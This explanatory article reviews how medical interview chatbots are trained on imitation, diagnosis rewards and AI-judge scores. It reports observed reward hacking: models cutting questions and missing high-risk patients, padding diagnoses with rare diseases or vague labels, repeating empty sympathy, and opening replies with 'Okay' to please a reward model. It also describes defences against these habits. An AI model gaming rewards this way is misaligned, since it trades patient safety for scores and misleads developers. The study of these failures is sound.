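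The findings about people in these studies should stay useful longer than the findings about a particular model. Patients can still leave out symptoms when they use a new chatbot, though it may be better at asking for them. Researchers could use the conversations from these studies to build more realistic simulated patients, then check whether the simulated patients struggle with the same cases as real people.

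Repeating simulated consultations with people needn't take years. Bean and colleagues collected their responses in under two months and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total for the final sample. The scenarios, software and analysis cost more, and healthy volunteers can't show whether a chatbot harms sick people. But a developer who already runs thousands of simulated consultations could probably afford to repeat a few hundred with people.

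## What happens when chatbots are trained on these scores?

When developers train a chatbot on a score, it picks up whatever habits raise that score, including bad ones. Next-word training on recorded consultations teaches a chatbot to imitate the recorded replies, which is roughly what per-turn similarity measures. Reinforcement learning on the final diagnosis trains it for diagnostic accuracy. Some newer methods also reward the chatbot for the questions it asks. This has improved interviews in tests, but chatbots can also learn to earn these rewards without asking better questions.

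### Copying the doctor

In next-word training, a model predicts each word of the doctor's turns in a recorded consultation from everything before it. Training adjusts the model to make the doctor's actual words more probable. As in a frozen-transcript test, the model always continues from what the real doctor and patient said, so it never practices responding to answers to its own questions.

Training normally gives every word equal weight. Suppose a doctor replies to the man with chest pain, "Hello, thank you for your message. Does the pain come on when you exercise?" A simplified reward gives the chatbot one point for each word it predicts correctly. If it predicts "eat" instead of "exercise" but gets every other word right, it scores 13 out of 14. It has learned the doctor's manners and grammar, but it would ask the useless question. Similarly, the fine-tuned model's answers in *When Metrics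 Disagree* became more like the reference replies without getting better ratings.

Doctors also diagnose in different ways. In *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe some who gather information first and others who suggest a diagnosis early and then check it. The researchers suspect that training on both groups' preferences is why medical chatbots of the time either diagnosed too soon or never stopped asking questions.

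The PLPF training method adds a reward for following a set procedure. Its developers drew a doctor's procedure as a flowchart and turned it into six rules, such as checking the patient's condition before making a diagnosis. Annotators marked how well parts of 400 online consultations followed the rules, and a model learned to give similar marks. For unfinished consultations, the developers then compared the recorded doctor's reply with one from ChatGPT, including how the conversation might continue after each. They trained the chatbot to prefer the reply that led to a better mark. A diagnosis earned very little if the chatbot hadn't gathered information first.

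To test the result, GPT-4 played 72 patients from a textbook on practical exams, and two doctors marked each five-round interview against a checklist.

| Model and training | Key symptoms found | Key tests identified | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan, imitation only | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| Baichuan, with PLPF | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, imitation only | 15.9% | 30.1% | 33.8% |
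| Qwen, with PLPF | 25.9% | 44.1% | 54.4% |

The order built into the marks mattered, as the Baichuan version made the correct diagnosis only 42.6% of the time when the researchers simply added up the marks for the six rules. Doctors marked the interviews, so the gains can't come merely from learning to score well with the model that supplied the training marks. But these were small models from 2023, and even with PLPF they found only about a quarter of the key symptoms.

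### Rewarding the right diagnosis

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot holds whole consultations with a simulated patient, and a program scores them. Training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring consultations more likely. If only the diagnosis counts, a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct diagnosis reached through a careful interview.

Suppose a chatbot gets 1 point for a correct diagnosis and loses 0.05 points for every question. Of 100 patients who report chest pain after eating, 90 have reflux and 10 have a narrowed coronary artery. A chatbot that immediately tells everyone they have reflux averages 0.90 points. One that asks four questions and is always right averages

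1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80

Training on this reward would favour the guesser, which misses all ten heart patients. Without the penalty for questions, the careful chatbot would score 1.00 to the guesser's 0.90, but the reward would not discourage it from asking 50 questions. A better fix is to penalise dangerous mistakes heavily. Deducting 4 points for each missed heart patient would lower the guesser's average to 0.50.

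In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) observed this kind of shortcut in a simplified simulation. They trained MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, on simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain. The model could ask about any of 18 findings, losing 0.03 points per question, before choosing an action such as emergency treatment. The value of each action depended on how ill the patient was. Because the researchers had set all the probabilities, they could calculate the best strategy, which averaged 3.9 questions.

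Training on this reward raised the model's average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but cut the number of questions it asked per patient from 2.5 to 1.8. Its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the fall is an illustration rather than a reliable estimate. For one of these two, the trained model most often asked a single question and then admitted the patient to hospital, when the best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment.

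The same thing happened in a task about repeat prescriptions, where the model had first learned by imitation to ask careful questions. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, while the average number of questions it asked fell from 2.8 to 1.3. On the seven high-risk patients, its score dropped from 0.195 to 0.032.

A chatbot can also exploit the program that checks its diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case to collect points. The checker also gave higher scores to vague diagnoses that fit many diseases. For the man with chest pain, such a diagnosis might be "a disorder of the heart or digestive system".

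The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the case or basic medical knowledge, such as one that is impossible for the patient's sex. To catch vague answers, they compared each diagnosis with the wrong alternatives that the original doctors had considered. A diagnosis that also matched most of those alternatives counted as too vague.

### Rewarding the questions as well

In MedDDC-Eval, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 912 hospital cases that were not in their test, rewarding both the diagnosis and the questions. The chatbot held eight consultations of up to seven turns for each training prompt, and each consultation's reward counted relative to the others for that prompt. One part of the reward depended on whether another model could reach the right diagnosis from the history the chatbot collected. Another part, the trajectory reward, depended on how well the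 chatbot's questions matched the annotators' list of important ones.

They also trained versions that each lacked one of these two rewards. The table shows the diagnosis, trajectory and total scores from their test. The shared diagnostic reader made every diagnosis.

| Training | Hospital: diagnosis | Hospital: trajectory | Hospital: total | Online: diagnosis | Online: trajectory | Online: total |
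|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 48.1 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| Both rewards | 44.6 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 41.8 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| No diagnosis reward | 36.4 | 53.2 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 50.1 | 46.6 |
| No trajectory reward | 38.8 | 55.4 | 49.4 | 36.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 |

With both rewards, the total score rose by 9.6 points on the hospital cases (95% interval 7.6 to 11.8) and by 4.6 points on the online cases (2.4 to 6.8). The online gain came mainly from better questions, and the 2.0-point rise in the diagnosis score on those cases could easily be due to chance.

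Removing the diagnosis reward lowered the total score by 4.9 points on the hospital cases and 3.6 on the online cases. The chatbot trained without that reward asked the important questions sooner, which raised its efficiency score on the hospital cases from 82.9 to 90.8, but its histories led to fewer correct diagnoses. A developer who looked only at efficiency would have chosen this version despite its lower total score.

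Removing the trajectory reward lowered scores by 4.1 and 4.2 points. The trajectory score on the hospital cases was still 7.3 points higher than before training, so most of the improvement in the questions didn't require rewarding them directly. Both versions trained without one of the rewards had lower diagnosis scores on the online cases than the untrained model. All the training cases came from hospital records, so what the chatbots learned may have carried over poorly to the online cases. The researchers tested only one training configuration and did not measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

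*Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) takes its target facts from the notes doctors write about the relevant findings after seeing a patient. Hospitals have far more of these notes than recorded conversations. The researchers used notes on 4,972 patients with ten conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia, and kept 500 patients for testing. GPT-4o turned the notes into conversations for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate.

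In those conversations, nearly every question got a useful answer, which rarely happens with real patients. The model therefore also practised with a simulated patient and imitated its own best interviews. Finally, it held 15 interviews per patient and learned to prefer the high-scoring ones. The score was

reward = share of findings obtained + discounted credit for the diagnosis − penalty for length

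The discount was meant to keep chatbots from benefiting from lucky guesses. If the best interview with a patient uncovered 80% of the findings and another uncovered 8%, the chatbot got only a tenth of the usual credit for naming the same disease in the second interview.

Zhou and colleagues also built a version that learned one turn at a time. Before each turn, it wrote a summary of what it knew and a plan. A question earned 1 point if it brought out a new finding and nothing otherwise. A diagnosis earned more points the higher it ranked the correct disease and the more of the findings the chatbot had already obtained.

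| Model | Turns | Findings obtained | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 10.3 | 15.7% | 38.8% |
| After imitating conversations written from notes | 14.1 | 30.1% | 53.0% |
| After also imitating its own best interviews | 15.8 | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| After preference training on whole interviews | 27.5 | 55.4% | 62.0% |
| Turn-by-turn version, fully trained | 17.3 | 46.2% | 70.0% |
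| GPT-4o, for comparison | 22.9 | 33.2% | 49.0% |

Preference training on whole interviews made the interviews 74% longer and brought out many more findings, but the first diagnosis was no more accurate. The turn-by-turn version found fewer facts but was right more often. Its preference training shortened its interviews from 20.5 turns to 17.3, perhaps because the chatbot got no points for a question that found nothing but could still get points for a diagnosis.

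The comparison with GPT-4o favours the trained models because their training covered the same ten conditions as the test. Qwen2.5-32B played the patient in both training and testing, and also graded the test, so some of the gain may come from learning how that simulated patient answers. A practising clinician performed about as well as the trained model, but on only 20 simulated cases, which is too few to settle the matter.

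### Padding the interview

The longer interviews in *Note2Chat* brought out more facts, so the extra length was not all padding. But they also show that interviews can run too long when training rewards coverage and penalizes length too weakly.

Murphy and Saenz varied the strength of such a reward. They added a bonus for every answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and left it out when they tested the trained model. In a task about the dose of a blood thinner, the best strategy was to ask an average of about 2.8 questions per patient. The model asked 1.2 after training with a weak bonus, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a strong one. The strong bonus also lowered the average score from −0.022 before training to −0.091. The medium bonus brought the number of questions close to the best strategy's but didn't raise the score either, probably because questions could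 add little in this task.

A bonus was more useful for the patients with chest or abdominal pain. Across three training runs, it raised the average score from 0.285 with the outcome reward alone to 0.313, although the model still asked only 2.1 questions on average. The researchers had to set the bonus separately for each task, so a developer can't simply copy a value that worked on another one.

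Another defence is to make useless questions lower the score. Suppose a case has eight important questions and a chatbot asks all of them plus 16 others. Its coverage is 100%, but its F1 score is

2 × 8 ÷ (24 + 8) = 0.50

Zhang and colleagues used an F1 score for their trajectory reward. They also included terms to discourage repetition, too many questions in one turn, interviews outside the target length, and turns that all began the same way. They kept these terms in every version they trained, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped.

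### Pleasing the judge

An AI judge can reward qualities that a list of questions leaves out, but a chatbot may learn only to appear to have them. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Doctor-R1*, where they trained a model based on Qwen3-8B. Their judge scored every turn on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, information gathering and empathy, and the chatbot also got a reward for the final diagnosis. Early in training, the chatbot began to repeat sympathetic statements that contained little information, because they raised its empathy score.

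The researchers caught this by reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. They adjusted the weights and the penalties for serious failures. In the final version, a turn that the judge considered unsafe got −1 however kind it was, and one with bad reasoning or false medical information got −0.75. Lai and colleagues say later checks showed the changes worked, but don't report how often the empty sympathy occurred before or after.

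Removing these penalties raised the share of unsafe responses from 0.8% to 1.8%, or from roughly four to nine in 500 test cases. The judge used to count them was also the one used in training. Removing the whole turn-by-turn reward lowered accuracy on MAQuE from 60% to 52% and empathy from 94 to 63 out of 100. Coverage fell only from 39% to 36%, so the chatbot's better diagnoses with the reward did not come from finding many more facts.

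Training for longer can make this kind of gaming worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot for mental health counselling, which involves no diagnosis. They rewarded it using a model that predicted which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. The reward kept rising, but the chatbot's score on MindEval, a separate counselling test, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. It had also learned to pack several questions into one.

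To address the gaming, Baldo and colleagues updated the penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model checked a sample of replies for suspicious habits that the reward seemed to encourage. It could then add a penalty, which a separate judge applied to later replies. With these penalties, the chatbot ended with a lower reward than before but a MindEval score of 3.80. Letting the chatbot practise whole conversations did not by itself prevent the gaming.

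### Gains under a different judge

Doctor-R1 also improved on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 marked, scoring 36.3 compared with 25.1 for the model it started from. But HealthBench tests only single replies. Lai and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and two physicians mark 40 cases to check the training judge. The physicians rated Doctor-R1 about as highly as the much larger Baichuan-M2, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the training judge's, which is weak support for a judge that had shaped every turn the chatbot took.

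Zhang and colleagues later tested Doctor-R1 on their own Chinese cases. Its trajectory score on the hospital cases was 40.3, the lowest of eight chatbots. Its good results on another test didn't carry over to this one. This doesn't show that the training failed, because they didn't test the model Doctor-R1 was built from.

The check on their own trained model was less independent. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged it during training and the older DeepSeek-V3 judged the main test, and two models from one company may share preferences. The trained model's lead in diagnosis on the online cases disappeared when GPT-5.4 was the reader.

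Some other forms of gaming are feared but have not been observed. Lai and colleagues warn that a chatbot might collect points by repeating safe questions, but the example they report seeing is the empty sympathy. AI judges also tend to give higher scores to long replies and to their own model's conversations, so training against one could strengthen both tendencies. None of these experiments measured whether that happens in medical interviews, or whether the habits they did observe harmed real patients.
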